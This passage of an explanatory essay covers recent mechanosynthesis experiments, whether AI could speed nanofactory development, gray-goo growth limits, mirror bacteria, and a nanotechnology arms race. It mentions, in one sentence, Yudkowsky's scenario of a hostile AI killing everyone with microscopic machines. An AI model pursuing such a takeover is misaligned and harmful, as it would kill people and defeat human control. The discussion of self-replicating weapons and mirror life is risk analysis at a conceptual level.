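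One of Moriarty's main obstacles was that researchers seldom know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, so they find it hard to predict what the tip will do to a molecule. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) introduced a way round this by reversing the usual setup. The moving probe is a flat piece of silicon, and the sharp tips are identical molecules standing on the surface below it. Each molecule can image the probe and react with it, so the researchers know the structure on both sides of the gap. They first used the method to pull hydrogen atoms off the probe.

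Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, then used it to build with carbon. Their molecular tool stands on three legs. Its body is adamantane, a tiny cage with the same arrangement of atoms as diamond, with a germanium atom in place of one carbon. The germanium holds a pair of carbon atoms, and an iodine atom caps the pair until the researchers need it. They work in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, or −269 °C. A transfer goes as follows:

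1. Pulses of voltage remove two hydrogen atoms from the silicon probe and expose two reactive silicon atoms.
2. Away from that site, a higher voltage strips the iodine from the tool.
3. The researchers line up the carbon pair with the exposed silicon and set the voltage to zero.
4. They bring the two surfaces together and draw them apart, going 0.05 nanometres closer each time and taking a new image after each attempt, until the image changes.
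5. As the surfaces separate, the bond between germanium and carbon breaks. The carbon pair stays behind and its free end bonds to the second silicon atom.
6. A fresh molecule images the result and can make the next transfer.

The first carbon pair landed as planned in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. A second pair beside it succeeded in 71 of 73. The researchers also added a pair to one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms. This worked in 45 of 49 attempts for the first chain and 27 of 32 for a second chain next to it. If the four steps fail independently, about 70 per cent of attempts to build both chains would succeed. The largest pattern was an X of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms.

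In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on bare silicon, without hydrogen to protect the surrounding surface. At one type of site, it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many other cases it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. The bond energies help to explain both results. The researchers calculated that breaking the tool's germanium–carbon bond takes 5.21 electronvolts and breaking the new silicon–carbon bond takes 5.18, so either may break first. The bonds that hold a silicon atom in the surface are only about half as strong, although there are three of them.

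The researchers then replaced the germanium with carbon, which binds the carbon pair more tightly, and gave the tool shorter legs. The new version removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. They used it to remove about ten silicon atoms one after another, and to pick up stray silicon atoms as a basic form of error correction.

In these experiments, the tools made and broke strong bonds in a vacuum, with no enzyme or liquid and no voltage at the critical moment. Smalley had said this could not be done with any precision. But the results on bare silicon supported his warning that pushing two molecules together does not determine how they will react. The researchers gained control by changing the tool and preparing the surface, which is roughly what Drexler had told Smalley chemists would do. So far, these tools can only remove hydrogen, remove silicon and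 add pairs of carbon atoms.

The results would be more convincing if an independent laboratory confirmed them. Both 2026 papers come from one company, CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, and both were co-written by Freitas and Merkle, long-standing advocates of molecular manufacturing. The researchers identify what they have built mainly by comparing microscope images with simulations, and the images alone cannot establish the exact bonds within a carbon pair.

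### Machines made of DNA and protein

Another approach starts with biological molecules. In DNA origami, strands of DNA fold themselves into planned shapes. A single test tube can hold huge numbers of copies, which avoids the slowness of a microscope that works on one site at a time. But Moriarty said in 2014 that researchers had very little idea how to go from structures of 20 nanometres to structures of a millimetre. The parts must also bind weakly at first so they can slide into place, then strongly so the product holds together.

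Simple self-assembly also has no means of correcting mistakes, the National Research Council pointed out, so the chance of a perfect product falls as the number of parts rises. Cells can still build complex structures because they don't rely on self-assembly alone. For example, a bacterial ribosome can assemble itself in a test tube from about 55 proteins and several strands of RNA, but other ribosomes have to make those proteins first.

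A British team has made a molecular machine, an arm that picks up another molecule, carries it to a new position and releases it, driven by chemical changes such as a change in acidity. The arm moves a ready-made molecule, whereas an assembler would have to build one.

Protein design, the starting point of Drexler's 1981 plan, has advanced the most. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for using computers to design proteins that have no counterpart in nature, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Designed proteins are soft molecules, however, and nobody has used them to build the stiff machinery that *Nanosystems* calls for.

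### The distance to a general assembler

The microscope experiments come closest to what Drexler described, so they are the fairest ones to measure against his designs.

| | Drexler's designs | Cowie and colleagues and Blue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Amount built | One kilogram in under three hours | 18 carbon atoms |
| Speed | Over a million operations a second per device | One transfer at a time, with repeated imaging |
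| Failures | As few as one in 10<sup>15</sup> operations, by calculation | 3 to 16 per cent when adding carbon, none in 163 silicon removals |
| Supply of tools | Machinery that works continuously | A fresh molecule for each carbon pair |
| Products | A wide range, including more factories | Short carbon chains and small gaps in a silicon surface |

Without repair, even a low failure rate makes a long sequence of steps unlikely to succeed. If each step fails with probability *e*, the chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At the 93 per cent success rate for a single carbon pair, nine pairs in a row would succeed about 54 per cent of the time, and a hundred in a row about once in 900 attempts. The arm that Drexler designed on paper has about 4 million atoms. To have an even chance of building something that size from carbon pairs, a machine could fail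 no more than about once in 3 million transfers. The 100 successes in a row at removing silicon fall far short of showing such reliability, because they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. Reliable repair would make a much higher failure rate tolerable.

A machine that handled atoms one at a time and failed only once in 10<sup>15</sup> operations would still leave about 50 billion misplaced atoms in a kilogram of carbon. A large product would therefore have to tolerate faults, which is why Drexler planned for spare machinery.

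Speed may be less of an obstacle to the first small machine than to the first factory. A microscope that made one perfect transfer per second would place 4 million atoms in 23 days. Today's microscopes are much slower, since a single image usually takes several seconds to minutes, but better automation could help. A factory needs trillions of devices, so the first machines would have to build others. Nothing built in the 2026 experiments has moving parts or can copy itself.

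Temperature is another gap between the experiments and a desktop factory. At 4 kelvin, thermal motion displaces an arm of a given stiffness only about a ninth as far as at room temperature, so the cold removes much of the motion that stiff parts are supposed to limit. The silicon results at 77 kelvin are encouraging, but a desktop factory would have to work at a much higher temperature.

### Whether AI could shorten the distance

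Forecasts of molecular manufacturing have a poor record. In the mid-1990s Drexler gave 2015 as a rough date for molecular nanotechnology, and in 1999 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed 2010 at the latest. A research group that included Freitas and Merkle later hoped for commercial nanofactories by 2030. In 2015 Drexler did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised effort might build them in that time.

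titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether AI would change this. The author, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, took the title from Yudkowsky's name for the microscopic machines with which he imagined a hostile AI killing everyone. Much of the essay is about how hard it is to place one pair of carbon atoms on diamond. In an early simulation by Freitas, Merkle and their colleagues, the tool failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five when it held the pair with germanium, and every time when it used silicon. A later simulation gave better results, which titotal found hard to believe. The tools were also liable to stick to one another.

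Moriarty's team had less success in the laboratory, where ten months of work on diamond produced only a few blurred images of its surface. Whenever the microscope's tip lost its sharp end, the team had to move it to a metal sample, repair it and bring it back. The researchers made more progress after switching to silicon, where they could usually restore the tip on the spot. titotal concluded from this that the line of research was "fairly dead" and that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current pace, if they were possible at all.

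The 2026 results make part of this argument out of date. Less than three years after titotal wrote, researchers were reliably placing carbon pairs on silicon with a germanium-based tool. Diamond is still as difficult to work with as it was, and titotal had suggested that any working nanofactory would probably use some other material. The results do not yet contradict Moriarty's estimate of about 30 years for small three-dimensional objects, since a few short chains on a surface hardly count as an object.

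titotal expected AI to bring only modest gains in the following decade. Exact quantum calculations are impossibly hard for all but the smallest systems, so chemists use approximations, and a good simulation can still take days or weeks on a supercomputer. After that, somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed. A robotic laboratory could take over some of this work, but people would have to build it first with ordinary tools. AI systems have improved enormously since 2023, when titotal mainly used ChatGPT to write code faster and to help with grant applications, so the part of the argument about what AI can do has aged badly. Improvements in AI do less to speed up the preparation of a clean surface.

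In the discussion that followed, one reader objected that titotal was asking about the wrong kind of AI. The reader argued that a million cooperating superintelligences could run far more simulations and experiments than human scientists have so far, and could direct people to do the physical work. The reader guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance of some powerful nanofactory in such a world, but only about 5 per cent that it would use diamond-like materials. titotal thought that so many superintelligences were unlikely to cooperate, and that the speed of experiments would still limit progress. Both more or less admitted that they had little evidence for any particular number.

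The main question is whether progress is limited by ideas or by experiments, and the work on silicon gives some support to each side. Blue and colleagues predicted that changing the tool's structure would make it favour removing silicon, and it did. An AI system could propose and screen thousands of such changes. But the calculated energies for the original tool were too close together to predict what it would do, so the researchers had to test it and count the results. AI could speed up the counting too. Blue and colleagues mention machine learning as a way to sort the images that reveal a tool's condition, and a program that did this reliably might run the microscope day and night.

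How much AI could help also depends on the route. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that soft machines are hard to design but fairly easy to make, while hard machines are easy to design but cannot yet be made. If he is right, AI will help the soft route most, and its success with proteins fits that view. The remaining difficulty would be getting from soft machines to hard ones. Drexler had not written much about the final move away from liquids. The physicist Richard Jones, another of the five people interviewed for the 2015 review, could not see how anyone would make the transition, although he could not rule it out.

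## Self-replicating machines as weapons

Suppose that somebody overcomes these obstacles and builds a machine that can copy itself outdoors. It would differ from a bomb or a missile in that an attacker would have to make only one. If each copy starts making copies of its own as soon as it is complete, the population doubles once in every copying time. After a time *t*, a single machine has become

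*N* = 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>

machines, where *T* is the time one machine takes to make another. With a copying time of 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, 36 doublings take ten hours and produce about 69 billion machines. If each were the size of a bacterium, all 69 billion would weigh only about a fifth of a gram.

The danger comes from continued doubling. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) puts the mass of all living things at about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms and that of a replicator about a micrometre across at about 3 × 10<sup>−15</sup> kilograms. The ratio is about 1.7 × 10<sup>30</sup>, which is close to 2<sup>100</sup>, so about a hundred doublings would turn one machine with the mass of a bacterium into a population with the mass of all living things. If each doubling took 1,000 seconds, this would take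 about 28 hours. The machines would together weigh little more than 3 kilograms after the first 50 doublings, and half of the growth would come in the last 17 minutes.

This arithmetic proves little by itself, because it applies equally well to ordinary bacteria. The fastest bacteria copy themselves in 15 to 20 minutes, so one bacterium's descendants could in theory outweigh the rest of the living world within a day or two. This has never happened in the billions of years that bacteria have existed. The formula assumes that the copying time stays the same as the machines multiply, which is true only while each new machine can get food, energy and space as easily as the first did.

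### The physical limits

Freitas wrote his paper shortly after Joy's essay appeared, while he was working for Zyvex, a company that hoped to build assemblers. He called the gray goo disaster "global ecophagy", or eating the environment, and began with the fastest case. The simplest machine he thought could cause it had about 70 million atoms, including two of Drexler's arms and a small computer. He estimated that it would need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing slowed the copies down, they could use up the carbon in the living world in about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. He devoted the rest of the paper to what would slow them down.

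A replicator needs energy as well as raw material. Living things supply both, but rock supplies very little energy. Natural radioactivity in the Earth's crust produces less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while typical designs for nanomachines need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. Freitas therefore expected replicators to consume living things and leave most of the planet alone. On land, living matter holds about 10<sup>8</sup> joules of chemical energy per square metre, at least ten times what eight hours of bright sunshine would provide. But diamond stores about five times as much energy as the same volume of vegetable protein, so machines made of diamond-like material might run out of fuel before they had used all the carbon. The carbon they burned would enter the air as carbon dioxide and would still be lost to living things.

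Scarce elements could slow the copying further. Freitas compared the composition of published designs for machine parts with that of the human body and the Earth's crust. The element in shortest supply was sulfur, which makes up about 4 to 8 per cent of the weight of those parts but only 0.2 per cent of a human body. Machines that had to wait for it would take 19 to 41 times as long to copy themselves. This limit assumes that designers keep using sulfur. One of the parts was already more than 91 per cent carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and Freitas thought it very difficult but theoretically possible to build a whole replicator almost entirely from those four.

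Replicators also have to reach their food. Freitas assumed that they would drift on the wind at about 10 metres a second. At that speed, they would take more than three weeks to travel from a single site to the far side of the globe. With 10,000 sites spread evenly around the world, the time falls to about six hours. Distance would therefore slow an accidental release, which starts in one place, much more than a planned attack from many sites.

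Waste heat is a tighter limit. Replicators would give off heat as they worked, and the Earth can shed extra heat into space only by becoming warmer. Freitas worked out the shortest time that the last doubling could take without pushing the planet's average temperature above a chosen level *θ*:

*t* = *E* / (4π*R*<sup>2</sup>*εσθ*<sup>4</sup> − *S*)

Here *E* is the heat released during that doubling, *R* is the Earth's radius, *S* is the power that the Earth absorbs from the sun, *σ* is a physical constant, and *ε* measures how well the surface radiates heat. The result depends on how much heat the machines release for each kilogram they build, in megajoules (MJ):

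| Average temperature | 0.1 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 100 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 kelvin (about 4 °C of warming) | 14 hours | 2 months | 19 months |
| 300 kelvin (about 19 °C of warming) | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 373 kelvin (water boils) | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

Freitas thought 100 megajoules was the most likely value. This was Drexler's estimate for ordinary reactions in machines not designed to save energy. Plants need about 38 megajoules of sunlight to fix a kilogram of carbon, and Freitas doubted that early machines would be much more efficient than living things, which have been evolving towards efficiency for a very long time. He took 4 °C of warming as roughly the point at which climate monitoring would immediately detect the replicators. These assumptions give his best-known figure, that replicators that stayed below this threshold would need about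 20 months to consume the biosphere. However, this is the time for the last doubling alone. By his own rule, heat would limit growth for about twice as long in total.

The 20-month estimate depends heavily on the assumed efficiency. Drexler thought that machines using almost perfectly reversible reactions might release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would cut the time to 14 hours. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this. His calculation makes it unlikely that early replicators could consume the world in a day, but it doesn't rule out that later ones could.

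Replicators could also give off little heat by working slowly, but then plants would have time to grow back. Freitas estimated that the machines would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's living matter each year to outpace regrowth.

Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined appeared to allow early detection, though the amount of warning varied greatly. Thermometers could reveal replicators feeding on methane and carbon dioxide on the seabed before they had used a billionth of the carbon there. The warning could be much shorter for solar-powered airborne replicators that blocked sunlight, a danger Bostrom also mentioned. Freitas calculated that they could dim sunlight by 1 per cent, about the smallest change instruments could measure, in a little under two days, and that complete darkness would follow three and a half hours later. These times exclude the machines'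 spread around the world, which could take weeks from a single site, and better dust monitors might detect them much earlier.

An attacker might also have replicators multiply quietly before doing any damage. Freitas recommended infrared satellites in any case, but they might not be enough to detect this. He estimated that checking every cell on Earth except bacteria once a year would take about 10<sup>21</sup> monitoring machines. His early warning therefore depends partly on surveillance that only molecular nanotechnology could provide. The defences he described, a form of active shield, also depend on molecular nanotechnology.

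### Accidents and deliberate attacks

People worried about accidents long before Freitas did his calculations. In a 1972 lecture that Freitas and Merkle quote, the physicist Freeman Dyson predicted that people would learn to build self-reproducing machines in the following century. He thought such machines could end poverty, but that using them unwisely offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". Drexler's 1986 book described tough artificial bacteria that could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. He warned that humanity could not risk "certain kinds of accidents" with replicating assemblers.

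Bostrom put accidents below deliberate misuse because engineers could choose safe designs. The Foresight Institute had already tried to turn this idea into rules. Its guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle helped to draft in 1999 and 2000, rule out any artificial replicator that could multiply in a natural environment. They also recommend several safeguards:

- The machine would depend on an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so it would stop copying itself when the supply ran out.
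- It would receive its instructions by broadcast from outside, and could do nothing once the broadcast stopped.
- It would store its blueprint in encrypted form. Any copying error would scramble the blueprint, so the machine could not evolve as bacteria do.
- It would have a built-in date on which it stopped working.

Zyvex became the first company to endorse the guidelines, but they were voluntary. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a study of nanotechnology safety, covering issues such as the release of self-replicating machines into the environment. The final law required a study only of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible, which led to the National Research Council's review.

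By 2004, Drexler had come to think that useful factories do not need free-living replicators. He and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology made this argument in a paper that year, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*.

Freitas and Merkle reproduce a passage from Phoenix's organisation that explains why. To live in the wild, a replicator would need five abilities in one tiny package: moving around, protecting itself with a shell, carrying and reading a complete set of blueprints, breaking down whatever chemicals it found into usable feedstock, and building new machines from that feedstock. The fabricators in a nanofactory would need only the last of these, because the factory would supply everything else. They would do nothing if somebody removed them or unplugged the factory. A company would gain nothing from the enormous effort of adding the other four abilities, and nobody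 could add them by accident.

Drexler had a motive for playing down gray goo. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he complained that fear of runaway machines had hampered public debate and drawn attention away from more serious issues. But the argument doesn't depend on his motive, and he never claimed that dangerous replicators were impossible. He and Phoenix thought that people could build them "with great difficulty and little incentive", and they wanted a ban on anything resembling one. Freitas and Merkle said more bluntly that somebody may still build a machine that is undesirable, inefficient and unnecessary.

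Bostrom also doubted that safe designs would be enough, and he compared nanotechnology with nuclear technology to explain why. States could in principle have used nuclear technology only for peaceful reactors, but they also built large arsenals and kept them ready to launch at short notice, which created a risk of accidental war. He noted that a state might even make its weapons risky on purpose, because a threat can be more frightening when nobody fully controls the outcome. An army that wanted replicators to survive outdoors would have to leave out several of the safeguards in Foresight's guidelines, and accidents with these replicators could be as dangerous as an attack.

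### Who would want such a weapon

The military case for a self-replicating weapon is weak. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, discussed a replicating "genocide germ" that would kill only people with certain patterns in their DNA. He called it one of the most frequent "flights of fancy" about nanotechnology. He thought it possible, but dangerous to its makers and probably easy to defend against. He also argued that it would be useless against an equally advanced enemy whose war machine did not depend on people. He saw war as a contest to suppress the other side's capabilities before it can suppress yours. A germ that killed civilians would leave the enemy's automated factories and weapons running, so the enemy could still strike back.

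Most of Gubrud's argument applies even more strongly to gray goo, although he was not writing about it. A machine that ate any living matter would eventually reach its makers' own forests and crops, and would give the enemy strong reason to retaliate before then. Only his claim about defence is doubtful. Bostrom thought defence would be much harder than attack, and neither he nor Gubrud supported his view with a calculation.

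A government might try to make replicators safe enough to use by adding Foresight's safeguards. If the machines needed an artificial vitamin, for instance, they could not spread beyond the area where the army supplied it. A broadcast signal would also give the makers control, but the enemy might learn to jam it. Tighter control would make the weapon less of a threat to the whole world. Only replicators that nobody could control could cause extinction, and a government that expects to survive a war has little use for them.

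This leaves people who do not mind dying, people who want to make a threat, and people who make mistakes. Bostrom had in mind "suicidal regimes or terrorists". The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought gray goo had essentially no military value and only limited value to terrorists, but might be useful for blackmail, since cleaning up even one outbreak could be expensive and badly damage the area. It also worried about irresponsible hobbyists. Many people have released computer viruses they barely understood, simply because they could.

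At first, the people with a reason to release a replicator would probably be unable to build one. Gubrud expected developing assemblers to take a large programme costing billions of dollars, and thought it foolish to imagine that a small team could do it soon. A replicator that could digest every kind of living matter would be even harder to build, and Freitas expected it to require a long and deliberate effort. The governments and companies able to do this work would have the least reason to want such a replicator. This protection would weaken if general-purpose assemblers became common and people could copy an existing replicator design.

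Freitas thought that the greatest near-term risk might come from replicators simpler than those that could eat the whole living world. These machines would feed on a single uniform material and spread easily with it. His main example was the rubber of tyres and the tar in roads. Such machines could do enormous economic damage, but they would not be an existential risk in Bostrom's sense, because people could recover.

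### Mirror-image bacteria

The nearest biological equivalent of gray goo is a mirror-image bacterium. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* article with 38 authors, warned in December 2024 against creating mirror organisms. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of the scientists had previously hoped to make such organisms themselves but changed their minds after studying the risks. Their technical report is 299 pages long.

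Immune systems detect microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and the viruses that attack bacteria also rely on shape. Mirror molecules would often fail to fit. The scientists quoted in Boing Boing's *Here's a great new thing to worry about* (2024) wrote that mirror bacteria would probably evade many immune defences and many natural predators. They could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause widespread fatal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Even one that could live in only a few ecosystems might do irreversible harm.

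Freitas's calculations offer little reassurance about replicators that kill living things without consuming them. Gray goo gives off heat because it turns the living world into copies of itself, but a bacterium can kill an animal or plant that weighs vastly more than the infection does. Waste heat would hardly slow the bacterium down, and an infrared satellite would be unlikely to detect it. The same is true of any artificial replicator that kills this way.

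Mirror bacteria would have less to eat than ordinary bacteria because many nutrients in nature would have the wrong handedness for them. According to kz24.news' Russian-language report *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), British scientific advisers said that the reversed structure might help a bacterium escape the immune system but also interfere with some of the ways bacteria infect ordinary cells. Nobody has observed a mirror organism, so all of these predictions come from studying ordinary biology and individual mirror molecules.

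Mirror bacteria are still a more pressing concern than gray goo, because researchers can already make some of the parts and have a living model to imitate. In 2024 the scientists thought the ability to make a complete organism was at least a decade away and would require large investments. Two of them, writing for Think Global Health, gave a range of 10 to 30 years. As a weapon, a mirror bacterium would have much the same fault as Gubrud's germ, since it could infect its makers and their crops as easily as its intended targets. The main dangers would again be an accident or an attacker who did not care about that risk.

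The scientists recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless convincing evidence shows that they would be safe. They did not want to stop all research on mirror molecules, which resist being broken down in the body and could make longer-lasting drugs. Drexler and Phoenix had made a similar distinction for nanotechnology, since in both cases people can make the useful products without making a free-living replicator.

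Several of the scientists planned meetings for 2025 in Paris, Manchester and Singapore to discuss the findings and what to do about them. That year one of them, John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, said almost everyone agreed that creating mirror life was a very bad idea. Focus.ua's *Зеркальная жизнь — очень плохая идея* ("Mirror life is a very bad idea"), which reports his remark, adds that scientists know of no group actively trying to create it.

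By 2026 the discussion had reached governments and international bodies. According to kz24.news, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned that self-replicating mirror cells could, in some scenarios, spread among people or in the environment. *The Economist* urged countries not to fund the creation of mirror organisms, to monitor orders for unusual biochemical components, and to restrict AI systems that might help with such work. In July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life, reasoning that once a viable organism existed, it might be too late for the usual approach of watching for harm and then correcting the rules. The National University of Singapore hosted an international conference on the subject on 28 September.

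## Mass-produced weapons and the risk of an arms race

A stationary nanofactory could make weapons and more nanofactories, though it could not consume the living world as gray goo might. Many specialists in molecular manufacturing came to think such production a greater danger than gray goo. *Small Machines, Big Choices*, a conference abstract by Treder and Phoenix, puts a fast-moving arms race leading to global war first in its list of dangers and leaves gray goo off the list. Drexler had similar worries, and discussed the prospect of a "miniature arms race" in *The stealth threat*, a 2007 interview in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. GiveWell's notes of a later conversation (2014) record his suggestion that universities might one day study the "new and powerful weapons" that atomically precise manufacturing would enable, as they already study nuclear policy.

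Drones or missiles from a nanofactory would also suit a government far better than free-living replicators, because an army can aim drones and missiles, hold them in reserve and stop making them.

### Gubrud's argument

Gubrud explained the danger of an arms race in his 1997 paper. He had in mind two or more powers with roughly equal technology and resources, and he did not suppose that any of them wanted a war. His argument has five steps:

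1. People set the pace of arms production. They get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into wars. Machines that copy themselves, or factories run entirely by AI, would remove that limit and most of the cost.
2. Most countries have enough raw material to build an arsenal many times larger than any in history. With such factories, they could do so very quickly and cheaply.
3. No country could be sure that a rival would hold back. Because production grows by doubling, a country that started late would be outnumbered by roughly two to one for every generation of machines it had missed.
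4. Each would therefore hurry to start first, or at least not to be caught behind.
5. The growing forces would meet at sea, in space and along borders. At such close range, the side that attacked first could destroy much of the other's force before it could respond.

Gubrud described the result with two terms from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if surging ahead gives a country a significant advantage, so that each rival has a strong incentive to keep enlarging its arsenal. It is stable if rivals can match any increase and small differences hardly matter. A crisis is unstable if moving first gives a significant advantage in the fighting that follows, so that each rival has a strong incentive to strike first. One kind of instability can occur without the other. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, built tens of thousands of warheads, but by the later Cold War neither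 could expect to destroy all of the other's missile submarines in a surprise attack.

Gubrud thought that the basic machines might copy themselves in as little as 15 minutes. They would then build more specialised machines to make the weapons, and the whole build-up might take about a day. He expected early systems to be slower and to need special facilities, such as vats of fluid. He also expected the race to begin before anyone had a working assembler, once governments believed that a five-year effort could produce one. He thought that a winner would be ahead by a few years at most, because the cost of developing an assembler first would rise steeply with the size of the lead.

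The second step may not hold, because a country that can build a huge arsenal may choose not to. Gubrud estimated that the Cold War superpowers could have made several times as many nuclear weapons as they did without ruining their economies. They stopped because more warheads would have brought them little. But he thought countries were unlikely to leave such a large gap between what they had and what they could cheaply build. This is plausible for weapons that can destroy one another, since a bigger force can then defeat a smaller one. It is less plausible for weapons meant mainly to threaten cities, because a few hundred may be enough however many the other side has.

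### What a head start is worth

Some invented numbers illustrate why Gubrud cared so much about doubling. Suppose country A starts making drones three months before country B, and each makes 1,000 in its first month. If output never grows, A has 12,000 drones after a year and B has 9,000. After five years, A has 60,000 and B has 57,000, so the head start hardly matters.

Now suppose that output doubles every month. After a year A has about 4.1 million drones and B has about 511,000. A's advantage is eight to one, and it stays at about eight to one for as long as both keep doubling. In general, if *L* is the length of the lead and *T* is the time output takes to double, the leader's advantage in output is

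2<sup>*L*/*T*</sup>

For a lead of three months, this gives:

| Time for output to double | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.09 to 1 |
| 6 months | 1.4 to 1 |
| 1 month | 8 to 1 |
| 1 week | about 8,000 to 1 |

With Gubrud's 15-minute copying time, a lead of 45 minutes would be worth as much as three months in the monthly case.

Waiting is riskier when weapons output grows quickly. Suppose country B hears a rumour that country A has started a build-up. If output is constant, B can spend three months checking the rumour and give up only 3,000 drones of production. If output doubles monthly, the same delay could leave B outnumbered eight to one. B therefore has reason to start on weak evidence, and if the rumour was false, A now has a real build-up to respond to. Two countries that would both prefer not to race could end up racing because each fears falling too far behind if it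 waits.

B could catch up about a year after A began if it doubled its output every three weeks or so instead of every month. Growth would also have to end eventually. If both countries doubled monthly and ran out of energy or materials after twelve doublings, A would reach its limit three months before B, and its relative advantage would shrink from then on. A's leaders would foresee this and might be tempted to attack while they were still ahead. Gubrud saw the same temptation for a weaker country that had started in secret and for an established superpower watching a newcomer gain on it.

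### Forces in close contact

The fifth step would matter even if both sides had equal arsenals. In the Cold War, submarines carrying nuclear missiles could hide in the ocean, survive a surprise attack and retaliate. Gubrud thought that huge numbers of tiny sensors would make anything so large impossible to hide, and that the oceans would fill with small machines from both sides, all within reach of one another.

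Forces mixed together in this way would be vulnerable to a coordinated surprise attack. The attacker could secretly send its order in advance and have every machine strike at the same moment. The victim's machines might be programmed to fire back, but a warning could not travel between them faster than light, and in practice would be slower. As the build-up continued, the average distance between enemies would shrink, and so would the time needed to strike. Gubrud thought the problem would be worst in orbit around the Earth, where some weapons might act at or near the speed of light. On land, a country could keep enemy forces behind a border, although faster missiles would leave it very little time to respond.

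The argument assumes that sensors and weapons would improve faster than concealment, deception and hardening, but Gubrud did not calculate whether they would. It also assumes that the attacker could find nearly all of the victim's machines. If a tenth of them survived and could multiply, the victim might recover within four doublings.

Gubrud found some historical support in the early years of the nuclear arms race. Between the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, long-range missiles cut the warning of an attack from hours to minutes, and American plans still included a massive first strike if a major war seemed inevitable. During the crisis, President Kennedy's top military advisers wanted to attack Cuba at once. According to Gubrud, the Soviet commander there had standing orders to respond to an assault with short-range nuclear weapons. The US-Soviet confrontation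 became less volatile after both sides accepted that neither could win a nuclear war. This suggests that the most dangerous period comes while a technology is new and nobody yet knows what it can do.

### Why deterrence might not carry over

In their chapter on nanotechnology in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Phoenix and Treder updated Gubrud's argument for nanofactories and asked whether the deterrence that had prevented open war between the superpowers during the Cold War would work again. They gave three reasons for doubt. The Cold War had two main players, whereas many countries could join a race to build weapons with nanofactories. A nuclear weapons programme is slow, expensive and fairly easy to detect, but someone could easily smuggle a "starter" nanofactory and use it to build larger ones. The balance of power could also shift so quickly that nobody would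 trust an estimate of a rival's strength. They conceded that this uncertainty could make governments more cautious, but thought it could also tempt them to attack before a rival caught up.

They also worried about trade. Countries that depend on one another's goods have a reason to stay at peace, but a country with nanofactories could make almost everything it needed at home. It could also rebuild quickly after a war, so the winner would lose less from the destruction. Treder had made a related point about China in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, a 2005 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Nanofactories might help China reduce poverty, but if foreigners stopped buying Chinese goods, the economic turmoil could set off violent struggles.

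The claim about trade is weaker than the claims about secrecy and speed. Trading partners have often gone to war, as in 1914, so losing trade may raise the risk of war less than Phoenix and Treder feared. Countries with nanofactories might also have less to fight over, although Gubrud expected them to dispute the ocean floor, Antarctica and space once machines could exploit them cheaply.

Phoenix and Treder said little about particular weapons, because they knew of no detailed published study of what molecular manufacturing could produce. They imagined an uncrewed aircraft releasing thousands of much smaller ones that would search for targets together. They expected the main difficulty to be software, since it is much easier to add a motor to a design on a computer than to control that motor in a real robot. In 2008 this was a good reason to expect new weapons to arrive slowly. That reason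 is weaker now that AI systems can write software, although military robots still need extensive testing outdoors.

### Limits on the race

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious obstacle to the war Gubrud described. A country losing an arms race in drones could threaten to destroy its rival's cities. Gubrud accepted that nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology was very advanced, and he doubted that politicians would risk attacking a large nuclear arsenal even then. Yet he ended his paper by predicting that deterrence would become obsolete.

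Gubrud thought that several developments together could bring this about. Machines could dig deep shelters for a whole population, swarms of cheap interceptors could shoot down missiles, and insect-sized devices could enter an enemy's bases and disable its weapons. But a defence against nuclear weapons has to be nearly perfect. If interceptors stop 99 per cent of a thousand incoming warheads, ten still arrive. Gubrud acknowledged that the other side could also respond by building more warheads and hiding them better. His prediction would come true only if one country were far ahead in all of these technologies while its rival did little, and he thought such a lead unlikely. His argument that fear of such a lead would drive the race is stronger.

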